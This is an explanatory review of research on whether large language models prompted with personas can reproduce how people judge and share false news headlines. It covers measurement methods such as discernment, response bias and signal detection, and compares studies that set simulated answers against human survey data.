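# Can language models simulate human susceptibility to misinformation?

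## What is susceptibility to misinformation, and how is a language model made to simulate it?

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends it to deceive. Susceptibility to misinformation is a person's tendency to believe false claims or to be willing to share them. Psychologists mostly measure it by showing people a mixture of true and false news headlines and asking for a judgement on each. In the last few years, researchers have begun asking the same questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and instructing them to answer as a described person would. A model set up this way is called a simulated respondent.

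Simulating people with a language model is appealing partly because it saves money and time. *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2025) also gives an ethical reason, which is that repeatedly showing people deceptive content may harm them, and simulation avoids that risk. Simulation is useful only if the model's answers resemble people's, and they might do so in several ways.

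### The headline experiment

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, ran a typical version. They recruited about 1,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them 36 news stories in the form of Facebook posts, each with a picture, a headline and an opening sentence. Eighteen were made-up stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked, and the other 18 were true stories from mainstream outlets. Half of the headlines favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. They randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it.

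The wording varies little between studies. To measure perceived accuracy, researchers ask something like "To the best of your knowledge, is this headline accurate?" Participants answer yes or no, or use a scale, often with four points from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". The sharing question measures only intention, since participants don't post anything. Intention seems to track behaviour to some extent. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the headlines Mechanical Turk workers say they would share are also shared more on Twitter.

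How well people distinguish true headlines from false ones depends heavily on which headlines the researcher chooses. If the false headlines are absurd and the true ones are dull, people will seem very good at telling them apart. For this reason, Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, recommend pretesting headlines on a separate sample, and they publish their own pretest of 224 headlines.

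### Discernment and response bias

The usual score is discernment:

discernment = average rating of true headlines − average rating of false headlines

Suppose a participant rates four true headlines 4, 3, 3 and 2 on the four-point scale, and four false ones 1, 2, 2 and 3. The averages are 3.0 and 2.0, so discernment, the difference between them, is 1.0. The highest possible score is 3, for someone who rates every true headline 4 and every false one 1. A score of zero means the two averages are equal. Discernment in willingness to share is calculated the same way.

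Discernment leaves something out, as two more invented raters make plain.

| Rater | Average, true headlines | Average, false headlines | Discernment | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant above | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A doubter | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| A believer | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

All three raters separate true headlines from false ones equally well, but the believer rates false headlines one point higher than the doubter does. They differ in response bias, a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, regardless of whether they are true. The last column follows the method of Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*. Each value is the distance from the average rating of true headlines to the top of the scale, minus the distance from the average rating of false headlines to the bottom. For the doubter, this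 is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. A positive number means that the rater doubts true news more than they believe false news.

The distinction matters most when researchers test a remedy. A warning that makes people suspicious of everything will lower their belief in false headlines. If a study uses only false headlines, the warning will seem to work, even though people are no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

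Where the answers are simply "true" or "false", some researchers use signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, apply it to COVID-19 headlines. Let H be the share of true headlines that a person calls true (hits) and FA the share of false headlines that the person calls true (false alarms). Then

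d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. The quantity d′ measures discrimination and c measures response bias, with a positive c for a lean towards "false". Take an example from Pfänder and Altay: one group accepts 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, another accepts 80% and 50%. Simple subtraction gives 30 points for both. Both also have a d′ of 0.84, while c is +0.42 for the first group and −0.42 for the second. The two methods can part ways near the ends of the scale. A group that accepts 95% of true headlines and 65% of false ones still has a gap of 30 points, but its d′ is about 1.26.

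### How well people do

Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 experimental articles on accuracy judgements, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a large margin, 1.12 standard deviations, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in the same direction. They also had a response bias of 0.32 standard deviations towards calling news false. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual ratings were available, about 80% had a positive discernment score, and the rest did no better than chance.

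This general human baseline varies with who is tested and how. Discernment was higher in American samples than elsewhere, and higher on four-point scales than with yes-or-no answers. Adding a picture to the headline made people more sceptical. A political slant against the participant's own side also made them more sceptical, without clearly affecting discernment. Most of the false headlines came from fact-checking sites. Three papers that collected headlines automatically as outlets published them found lower discernment and a lean towards belief rather than doubt. Because there is no universal human score, a simulation should be compared with people who saw the same headlines and used the same scale.

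### Believing is not sharing

The meta-analysis covers only accuracy judgements, and willingness to share follows a different pattern. In the experiment by Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, participants rated true headlines accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones. Among those asked about sharing, the gap between true and false headlines was only 5.9 points. Politics mattered more, as people were 19.3 points more willing to share a headline that suited their party. For example, one fabricated story claimed that police had arrested over 500 members of a migrant caravan with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of the Republicans asked about its accuracy rated it accurate, but 51.1% of those asked about sharing would have considered sharing it.

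A later study in the same paper, with 710 participants, tried to separate the reasons people share false headlines. A control group said what they would share, while a second group had to judge the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding. The second group's sharing of false headlines was 51.2% lower than the control group's, and the researchers attributed this difference to inattention. Another 33.1% of the control group's sharing of false headlines was confusion, meaning that people shared the headline and also believed it. The remaining 15.8% was sharing by people who had just judged the headline inaccurate.

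That last figure is the source of a much-quoted 16%, which Pennycook and Rand (2021) report in their review *The Psychology of Fake News*. The 16% refers only to the false headlines that participants were willing to share, a much smaller set than all headlines, but it is often quoted without that denominator. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026), for example, cites it as 16% of headlines. The correct reading also weakens the idea that people share misinformation cynically. What people share differs from what they believe mostly because they do not stop to ask whether a story is true, and only occasionally because they share one they know is false.

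In the three surveys that Choi and colleagues use, believing false claims is moderately correlated with being willing to share them. The correlations range from 0.34 to 0.61, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. A good simulation has to reproduce a correlation of similar strength.

### From a person to a prompt

A language model takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". A persona prompt, which describes the person the model should imitate, works the same way, because the description shifts the probabilities of the answers that follow. Argyle and colleagues turned the records of real participants in American political surveys into a few first-person sentences each, covering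 ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue the text. They called the result a silicon sample.

Most recent studies use instructions instead of a first-person story. An invented example for a false health claim might run:

> Answer this survey as the person described below would. She is 58, lives in Ohio, finished high school and earns about $45,000 a year. She leans Republican, has some trust in scientists and uses Facebook daily. She discusses health mainly with her sister and one neighbour. Claim: "Celery juice cures high blood pressure." How accurate is this claim, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate)? Reply with a single number.

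The researcher fills in the template and sends it once for each participant, so that every human has a simulated counterpart. Pratelli and Petrocchi built 336 simulated participants on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, each from one person's answers to a 30-item personality questionnaire, and had each rate the 24 headlines that person had rated. Choi and colleagues describe each participant's demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people they talk to. They ask about belief and sharing in separate requests and forbid the model to answer "unknown". To make a digital twin, researchers build the prompt from one real person's more detailed earlier answers, then compare the twin's responses with that same person's.

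Researchers using this procedure must choose a model, a level of detail, and a temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. They must also decide whether to ask the questions one at a time or all together. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* that 66 of 75 preprints asked for a few answers at a time.

Simulating susceptibility is different from fact-checking, though the two are easy to confuse. A researcher who asks a model whether the celery juice claim is true is fact-checking, and the right answer is 1. If the researcher asks how the woman in Ohio would rate the claim, the right answer may well be 3. A model that always gave the factually correct rating would reach a discernment of 3.0 on the four-point scale, far above any ordinary group of people, and would therefore simulate them very poorly.

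The other related task is to predict how a whole population would answer, for instance that 30% of American adults would call the claim accurate. One method is to simulate individuals and add up their answers. Argyle and colleagues do this with backgrounds from a nationally representative survey, because the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. Each simulated person can pick one option or give percentages for all the options, which the researcher averages; *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares the two. A cruder method is to ask for the answer of a typical human or a typical citizen of some country, and *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) uses both versions as baselines. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), which includes tests on GLM-5.2 and Gemma-4-26B, argues for modelling the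 spread of opinion directly and assigning answers to characters afterwards, because separately simulated people cluster on one default answer. A method may predict a population's answers well without predicting how a particular person, such as the woman in Ohio, would answer.

### Two stages of training

A model's response to a persona prompt depends on how developers trained it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, which includes rumours, corrections of rumours, and a great deal of writing about what sort of person believes them. Pretraining therefore supplies the associations that a simulation relies on. Alignment training then uses example answers, ratings of the model's output, or written rules to make the model helpful, truthful and unwilling to do harm. The original GPT-3 was only pretrained, whereas today's chat models have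 gone through both stages. Training a model to be truthful conflicts with asking it to play someone who is wrong. Alignment training may also narrow the range of answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite earlier work in which training on human ratings reduced the variety of a model's output, but they caution that this does not prove that such training caused the narrowing in the models they tested.

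### Five tests of a match

Researchers who say that simulated answers "match" human ones may mean any of five things: that the averages agree, that the answers are equally spread out, that each simulated person answers like their human counterpart, that the same traits predict the same answers, or that an intervention changes the answers by the same amount. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 papers, 14 of which compared their simulations with human data. All 14 compared averages, but only nine compared spread.

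Averages are the easiest result for a simulation to reproduce, but also the least informative. Suppose four people rate one false headline, and two simulations are used to reproduce their ratings.

| | Humans | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
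| Correlation with the humans | | 0 | 0 |

Both simulations get the average exactly right. Simulation A has too little spread (under-dispersion). Simulation B gets the spread right as well. But neither shows who believes the headline. For example, Simulation A gives Ana, who rejects the headline outright, a higher rating than Carla, who rather believes it. You could use either simulation to learn the group's average belief, but not to find the people most in need of help.

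The choice of error measure can hide this. Simulation A's answers differ from the human answers by 1.0 point on average, and Simulation B's by 1.5. A looks better, but only because its answers stay near the middle of the scale, where no error can be very large. Giving everybody 2.5 would also produce an average error of 1.0.

Suchecki and Florès found something similar with real data. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in the European Social Survey and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions, none specifically about misinformation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simulated answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answer for a given profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. Real people's answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer for their own profile, so the models' answers were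 more typical than the people's. It isn't reasonable to expect a simulation to match individuals perfectly, because people don't repeat their own answers perfectly either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that allow for this by dividing a simulation's accuracy by participants' accuracy in reproducing their own earlier responses.

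Researchers test the relations between traits and answers by fitting the same statistical model to the human and simulated data. They check, for instance, whether trust in science predicts disbelief equally strongly in both. A common measure is explained variance, or R², the share of the differences between respondents' answers that their recorded traits can predict. Human answers are noisy, so the human R² is often low, and a much higher R² in a simulation means that traits predict its answers too well. A simulation can also misrepresent how answers relate to one another. Lam and colleagues simulated 2,012 Singaporean survey participants with GPT-5.4. The averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little, and the connections between opinions bore little resemblance to those in the human data.

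In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) found that simulations that did well on one test often did badly on another. Cummins simulated 85 people on two psychological scales in 252 ways, varying the model (from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5-mini), the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details and the grouping of questions. The tests covered the ranking of participants, the distribution of answers and the correlation between the scales.

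A treatment effect is the average change in answers that a message, cue or intervention causes, and anyone designing a remedy wants to know it. One remedy is the accuracy nudge, a short prompt that makes people think about accuracy before they decide what to share. Suppose a nudge lowers the share of people willing to pass on a false headline from 40% to 35%, and a simulation gives 38% in both conditions. The simulation is within three percentage points of the human result in each condition, but it misses the entire five-point drop.

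Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that predict people's answers well also estimate treatment effects well. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Compared with simple regressions fitted to human data, the models' errors were 1.07 times as large for people's answers and 2.10 times as large for treatment effects. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual answers in the control group made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. These are small models, and stronger ones may estimate effects better, but accurate answers would still not show that they do. Li and Ji repeated the analysis on an experiment with six messages meant to protect people in 12 countries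 against climate disinformation, and again found that realistic answers did not reliably indicate accurate effects.

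## Do simulated survey answers match what real people believe and share?

One of the earliest studies, *Simulated Misinformation Susceptibility (SMISTS)* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2024), reported the most encouraging result, concluding that GPT-4's answers aligned closely with human ones. It tested GPT-4 in place of human participants as a cheaper way to develop psychological inoculations, which are messages that prepare people to resist misinformation before they see it. Developing these messages usually takes many rounds of testing on people. Two later studies compared each simulated respondent with a real person and got much less favourable results. The studies disagree mostly because they counted different things as a match.

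### GPT-4 plays 160 characters

Language models tend to turn a short list of traits into a caricature. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write ten life stories for each of 16 traits, such as "elderly" and "distrusts scientists", fixing only that trait and letting the model make up the rest. GPT-4 then read each story and answered as its character, rating on seven-point scales how accurate claims were and how willing the character would be to share them. The claims were about COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, the 2020 US election, genetically modified crops and climate change. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times, and scores from different runs correlated at about 0.9 or higher.

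GPT-4 also refused fewer questions when the persona prompt was a life story. In a small trial with 30 questions per test, it refused none, compared with 6 to 17 when the prompt was a self-introduction or an interview, the formats that Argyle and colleagues had used.

Ma and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 200 people recruited online, who rated the accuracy of 25 false claims that Snopes had checked less than a week earlier. The claims were so recent that neither the participants nor GPT-4 was likely to know already that they were false. GPT-4 rated them as more accurate than older false claims. The researchers report that its average ratings were close to the human ones, but the paper doesn't include the human averages needed to check this.

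It does report regression coefficients, which show how much a rating changes with one trait when the others stay the same. The human and simulated coefficients have the same sign in 31 of 35 cases (seven traits in each of five topics) for accuracy ratings, and in 27 of 35 for sharing. Their sizes match less well, as the accuracy coefficients for two of the traits show.

| Topic | Education: people | Education: GPT-4 | Trust in scientists: people | Trust in scientists: GPT-4 |
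|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +0.23 | 0.00 | −0.48 | −0.04 |
| War in Ukraine | +0.50 | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.10 |
| 2020 US election | +0.46 | −0.29 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| Modified crops | +0.36 | +0.37 | −0.69 | −0.03 |
| Climate change | +0.27 | +0.38 | +0.58 | +0.21 |

Better-educated participants gave the false claims higher ratings on every topic. Ma and colleagues suspect this odd result comes from their sample, which was young and left-leaning, with 67.5% holding at least a bachelor's degree. GPT-4 reproduced the education effect on only two of the five topics. It got the direction of the effect of trust in scientists right every time, but its coefficients ranged from about a third of the human ones to less than a twentieth. Some of that difference may come from how trust was measured, since the participants filled in a questionnaire about it and the simulated characters did not.

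The paper also contains at least one error. A table of tests comparing the groups gives identical figures for genetically modified crops and climate change, almost certainly because someone copied a column twice.

In this study, the simulated answers matched the real ones in the direction of most group differences and, according to the researchers, in the averages. The study could not compare individuals, because none of the 160 characters corresponded to a real participant.

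### Three surveys, copied person by person

Choi and colleagues did build each simulated respondent from a real one. They used three existing surveys.

| Survey | People | False claims | One of the claims | How people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health, 2023 | 486 | 5 | A copper bracelet can treat diabetes | Average belief 2.14 and sharing 2.18, both out of 7 |
| US climate, 2025 | 377 | 3 | One eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity | 40–59% agreed with each claim; 20–24% would share it |
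| South Korean pandemic politics, 2020 | 708 | 5 | Buying masks at a pharmacy leaks personal data for use in election fraud | Average belief 1.97 out of 4; sharing 1.27 out of 3 |

Because every claim was false, the study can't measure how well people or models tell true claims from false ones. The materials also differed slightly between people and models. The climate participants saw memes, which the researchers turned into text for the models, and the Korean participants answered in Korean, which the researchers translated.

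The profiles were unusually detailed. They included the participant's political leaning, trust in science, health literacy and social media use. The health survey's profiles also described the participant's personal network, meaning the people he or she talks to. They gave these people's age, gender, race, education and politics, and listed which of them knew one another.

Choi and colleagues wrote each profile in three ways. The original version put the network first, the second put it last, and the third replaced the individual answers with summary scores. They ran all three on 13 configurations of models from 2025 or earlier: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, and several versions of DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4.1-fast and Olmo-3.1-32B, some of which wrote out their reasoning before answering.

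The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the overall pattern of simulated answers differs from that of real ones. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. With the original profiles, the average of all 13 configurations scored 0.03 to 0.04 on the climate survey, 0.05 to 0.11 on health and 0.15 to 0.19 on Korean politics. Single configurations varied far more. On health beliefs, Grok-4.1-fast scored 0.041, while Olmo, answering without written reasoning, scored 0.513. No model was best throughout. GPT-5-mini came closest of all on climate sharing, at 0.006, but scored 0.194 on health beliefs.

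When Grok-4.1-fast answered the Korean sharing questions without reasoning first, the distribution of its answers was close to the human one (a divergence of 0.023), but its answers had almost no correlation with those of the matching people (0.016). It produced roughly the right number of willing sharers but did not predict which people they were.

The correlations were low elsewhere too. They can be compared with the performance of a regression that Choi and colleagues fitted to the human answers and tested on held-out participants. The last column gives the square root of the regression's R², which is roughly the correlation between its predictions and the real answers.

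| Outcome | Average of 13 configurations | Best single configuration | Regression on human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, belief | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Health, sharing | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Climate, belief | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Climate, sharing | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Korean politics, belief | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Korean politics, sharing | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the two American surveys, the models predicted belief nearly as well as the regression did, even though the regression was fitted to several hundred real answers and the models were given none. The models did much worse at predicting sharing. The comparison is approximate because the first two columns use rank correlations and the last does not, but the gaps for sharing are too large for this to matter much.

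Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, made a similar comparison on general attitudes and values. They gave four models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, only demographic facts about each person. On the US General Social Survey, no model did better than a baseline table listing the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The models still reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well.

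### Believing and sharing become almost the same thing

The link between believing a false claim and being willing to share it, which is only moderate in people, was far stronger in the simulations of Choi and colleagues. These are the rank correlations:

| | Health | Climate | Korean politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
| Simulated, original profile | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |
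| Simulated, network last | 0.930 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Simulated, summary scores | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.742 |

The models could not copy an earlier answer, since each question was a separate request. The same few profile details probably pushed the answers about belief and sharing in the same direction. The real climate participants were about twice as likely to agree with a claim as to be willing to share it, so a good simulation needs many people who believe a claim but would not share it. It also needs some people who would share a claim they doubt.

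Simulated survey answers can also be too coherent on topics other than misinformation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, found that answers to different questions correlated more strongly in simulated data than in human data. But simulated belief and willingness to share do not always go together. In the study by Ma and colleagues, characters who distrusted scientists rated false claims about the war in Ukraine 5.30 out of 7 for accuracy, while characters who trusted scientists rated them 2.40. Yet the distrustful characters were slightly less willing to share the claims, at 2.20 against 2.40. This is a small exception, with ten characters in each group, but it shows that GPT-4 could separate belief from sharing.

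### Why traits predict simulated answers so well

In Choi and colleagues' linear regressions, explained variance (R²) ranged from 0.042 to 0.228 for the human data and from 0.58 to 0.87 for the simulated data.

A high R² does not prove that the models exaggerate the effect of traits such as trust in science, though they may. In an invented example, eight people rate one false claim from 1 to 7, and a model simulates their ratings.

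| | Four who trust science | Four who do not | Gap between the averages | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Simulation | 1.8, 1.8, 2.2, 2.2 | 2.8, 2.8, 3.2, 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.86 |

The simulation gets the effect of trust exactly right, since distrust adds one point in both rows. It leaves out everything else that makes people differ, such as having a cousin who sells copper bracelets or misreading the question. The total variation, which is the sum of each rating's squared distance from the overall average of 2.5, is 18 for the people and 2.32 for the simulation. The gap between the two groups accounts for 2 of that total in each case, so R² is 2/18 for the people and 2/2.32 for the simulation. Leaving out the other sources of variation makes R² nearly eight times as large.

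### How much of this comes from averaging the models?

Noise is a concern here because each simulated score is the mean of 13 attempts at the same person, whereas each real participant answered once. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all 13 configurations before calculating R² and the correlation between belief and sharing, because no configuration was consistently best.

Averaging answers across models can raise R² substantially. Suppose that traits account for a quarter of the variation in each model's answers and the rest is noise that is independent across models. Each model's R² is then 0.25, hardly above the highest human figure. Averaging 13 such models leaves the trait effect unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by 13, so R² rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75/13), or 0.81. Models nearly as unpredictable as people could therefore, when averaged, have produced results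 like those in the paper.

The paper gives no R² for any single model, but its appendix gives each configuration's correlation with the human answers. Noise weakens a correlation, so averaging the models' answers should strengthen it, and the improvement should be greater when the models are noisier. In the invented case, the correlation would become 1.8 times as strong. The improvement was smaller in the actual results for the original profiles. For health beliefs, single configurations had an average correlation of 0.17 with the human answers, while their combined answers had a correlation of 0.24, which is 1.4 times as strong. The other outcomes improved by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.5, excluding Korean sharing, where the correlations were too close to zero to compare. Dividing the published R² for each outcome by the square of its factor gives a rough R² for one model.

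| Outcome | People | 13 configurations averaged | One configuration, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, belief | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Health, sharing | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Climate, belief | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Climate, sharing | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Korean politics, belief | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Korean politics, sharing | 0.04 | 0.58 | – |

On these estimates, averaging accounts for a good part of the inflation, but not all. Correcting for it leaves a modest excess for Korean political beliefs but hardly reduces the excess for climate sharing. The estimates are probably somewhat low, because they treat every difference between models as noise. If GPT-5.1 and Grok differ partly because they weight politics differently, some of what averaging removed was also predictable from the profile.

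The belief–sharing correlations need more caution because averaging removes noise from both answers, which raises the correlation between them. The same rough method gives a single configuration a correlation of about 0.76 for climate, still far above the human 0.42, and about 0.52 for health, below the human 0.61. The health estimate is probably also too low, since a model that misreads a profile will probably do so for both questions. Even so, the published health result does not establish that belief and sharing are more strongly correlated in any single model than in people.

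Better evidence on R² comes from studies that tested models one at a time, although they covered general social attitudes rather than misinformation. Suchecki and Florès obtained an R² of 0.695 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.731 with GPT-5-mini, one of the models that Choi and colleagues used, compared with 0.192 for the matching Europeans. So a high R² does not require averaging. Repeating a question changed the model's answers little, with variation between runs only 12% as large as the variation in people's answers that the profiles failed to explain.

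Suchecki and Florès also separated the two possible causes of a high R², missing noise and exaggerated traits. They measured the variation that the profile produced as a proportion of the total variation in human answers. By that measure, too, the profile produced more variation in the models' answers than in people's, 3.2 times as much for Gemini and 2.4 times as much for GPT-5-mini. Unlike the simulation of the eight people, these models exaggerated the traits as well as leaving out the noise. In one of the extreme cases that Chen and colleagues found, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of it in simulated answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

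### Friends and family barely count

Choi and colleagues tested which parts of a profile were predictive, since R² only measures how well the whole profile predicts. They divided the traits into three blocks: demographics, attitudes and behaviour, and personal network. They then refitted the regression without one block and checked how much of the original R² was left. For example, if removing the network lowers R² from 0.20 to 0.10, half of the predictive power depended on information that only the network provided.

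In the human data, removing either the attitudes or the network caused a substantial loss for both belief and sharing. In the simulated data, removing the attitudes caused a much larger loss than it did for people, while removing the network caused little or none. The prompt described the participant's friends in detail, but this hardly affected the answers. The result was similar whether the network came first or last, so its position was not the reason. Summary scores, such as the average politics of a person's contacts, did not help either, so the amount of detail was not the reason.

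A second test, run on the combined human and simulated data, measured how much each trait's effect differed between the two. The differences were largest for trust in science, political leaning and social media use, which are also among the traits that appeared most often in the models' explanations of their answers.

The contrast between attitudes and networks is clear, but its exact size is uncertain in the human data. For Korean sharing, R² is only 0.042, so a loss of 0.01 is about a quarter of the total, and a different sample of 708 people might easily produce a loss twice as large or none at all. The regressions were also linear, so they could miss a model's use of the network if it were more complicated, such as reacting only when all of a person's friends share the same politics.

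This problem matters most to researchers who study how misinformation spreads. Two simulated women with the same politics and the same trust in science will give similar answers about the copper bracelet story, even if one's friends all believe it and the other's all laugh at it.

### Models impersonating crowd workers

The third study, *Impersonating the Crowd* (La Barbera, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025), tested smaller, older models on political statements. It used three datasets in which American crowd workers had judged statements already checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each dataset contained 120 statements, with ten workers judging each one. The researchers turned the 600 workers into personas, using their ideology, party, age, education, income and views on the environment and the US border. Six open-weight models, ranging from Gemma-3-4B to Llama-3.1-70B, then judged the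 same six statements as each worker had. The researchers tried nine prompts, from a plain instruction to act as the person to a request for an internal monologue.

The researchers reduced all ratings to true or false, so a coin toss would agree with a worker half the time. Depending on the model and prompt, average agreement with the individual worker ranged from about 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.63, which is somewhat better.

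Real workers also disagreed with one another a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was between 0.09 and 0.14 for the three human crowds. Simulated crowds scored higher in 49 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt, and scored 1.00 in six of them. In one dataset, all ten real workers agreed on only 2 of the 120 statements. Ten workers simulated by Llama-3.1-70B all agreed on 66, and ten simulated by Mistral-7B all agreed on 104, of which they got 50 wrong.

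Playing a role also usually made the models less accurate. In the same dataset, Llama-3.1-70B classified 72% of the statements correctly without a role, but only 58% on average when it impersonated workers. The real workers' combined judgements were right 82% of the time. The low agreement suggests that the models were making different mistakes from the workers, so their lower accuracy probably doesn't mean that they simulated the workers better.

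La Barbera and colleagues also noticed that the models' average accuracy was almost identical on two datasets that used the same statements with different workers. They take this to mean that the choice of persona hardly mattered. The unanimous verdicts are better evidence for that conclusion than the matching averages, because two similar groups of 200 Americans ought to produce similar averages even if every persona changed the answers.

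### Why the verdicts differ

Ma and colleagues tested whether simulated averages were close to human ones and whether traits shifted answers in the right direction. A simulation can pass both tests and still exaggerate the effect of every trait, confuse one individual with another and leave out most of the variety in human opinion. Choi and colleagues tested for those faults. Their results were foreseeable from the earlier study's group averages for older claims, in which characters whose stories centred on distrust of scientists rated false COVID-19 claims 3.90 out of 7 and those whose stories centred on trust rated them 1.20.

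The two teams also interpreted consistency across repeated runs differently. Ma and colleagues counted it in GPT-4's favour that repeated runs gave nearly the same scores, since this meant the answers weren't random. Such consistency is desirable in a measuring instrument but perhaps not in simulated people, because so much of what real people answer is unrelated to anything in their profile.

In the other two studies, Choi and colleagues found that profiles determined the answers far too strongly, whereas La Barbera and colleagues found that changing the persona made little difference. Differences in the models, topics and profiles may partly explain this apparent conflict, but both results can also be true of the same answers. In the example of the eight people, trust in science predicts the simulated ratings almost perfectly, yet those ratings only run from 1.8 to 3.2. If ratings below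 the midpoint of 4 count as "false", all eight simulated people answer "false", while three of the eight real people, with ratings of 4, 4 and 5, do not.

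## Do simulated people differ from one another as real people do?

Some people fall for false news much more often than others, and a useful simulation would show who they are. *Evaluating the Influence of Role-Playing Prompts on ChatGPT's Misinformation Detection Accuracy* (Haupt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists characteristics that earlier research has linked to susceptibility: age, education, political orientation, religiosity, personality, ways of thinking, mental health and prior beliefs. Pratelli and Petrocchi give a similar list that adds cultural background. Their sources include *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues.

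Many of these links are weak, and some change from one study to the next. Personality is one example. Psychologists often describe it with five broad traits, the Big Five: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Negative Emotionality (a tendency to worry and low mood) and Open-Mindedness. Calvillo and colleagues (2021) collected the data on 336 Americans that Pratelli and Petrocchi later used for their simulation. The more open-minded participants had better discernment, with a correlation of 0.35, and no other trait had a correlation above 0.19.

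Pratelli and Petrocchi summarise other human studies, which disagree even about Open-Mindedness. Ahmed and Rasul found that more open people in Singapore believed more misinformation. Sindermann and colleagues found no such link among 530 Germans, and Buchanan found no link with any of the five traits among 172 people in the UK. A simulation that matched the American participants perfectly might therefore be wrong about the Singaporean ones.

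### Real, exaggerated, invented and erased differences

A simulation can get a difference between groups wrong in several ways. In this invented example, 400 people and their 400 simulated counterparts judge one false claim, and 30% of the people and 30% of the counterparts call it accurate. Each row shows the same 400 split into two groups of 200.

| Groups compared | People who believe it | Gap | Simulated people who believe it | Gap | Difference in the simulation |
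|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust scientists / trust them | 40% / 20% | 20 | 41% / 19% | 22 | Real |
| Republicans / Democrats | 33% / 27% | 6 | 55% / 5% | 50 | Exaggerated |
| Rural / urban | 30% / 30% | 0 | 42% / 18% | 24 | Invented |
| Friends believe it / friends do not | 45% / 15% | 30 | 31% / 29% | 2 | Erased |

The overall average is correct in every row, so it can't reveal errors in the gaps between groups. Checking only the direction of the gaps would catch the rural–urban error but not the party one, because Republicans do believe the claim slightly more often. The last row resembles what Choi and colleagues found for personal networks.

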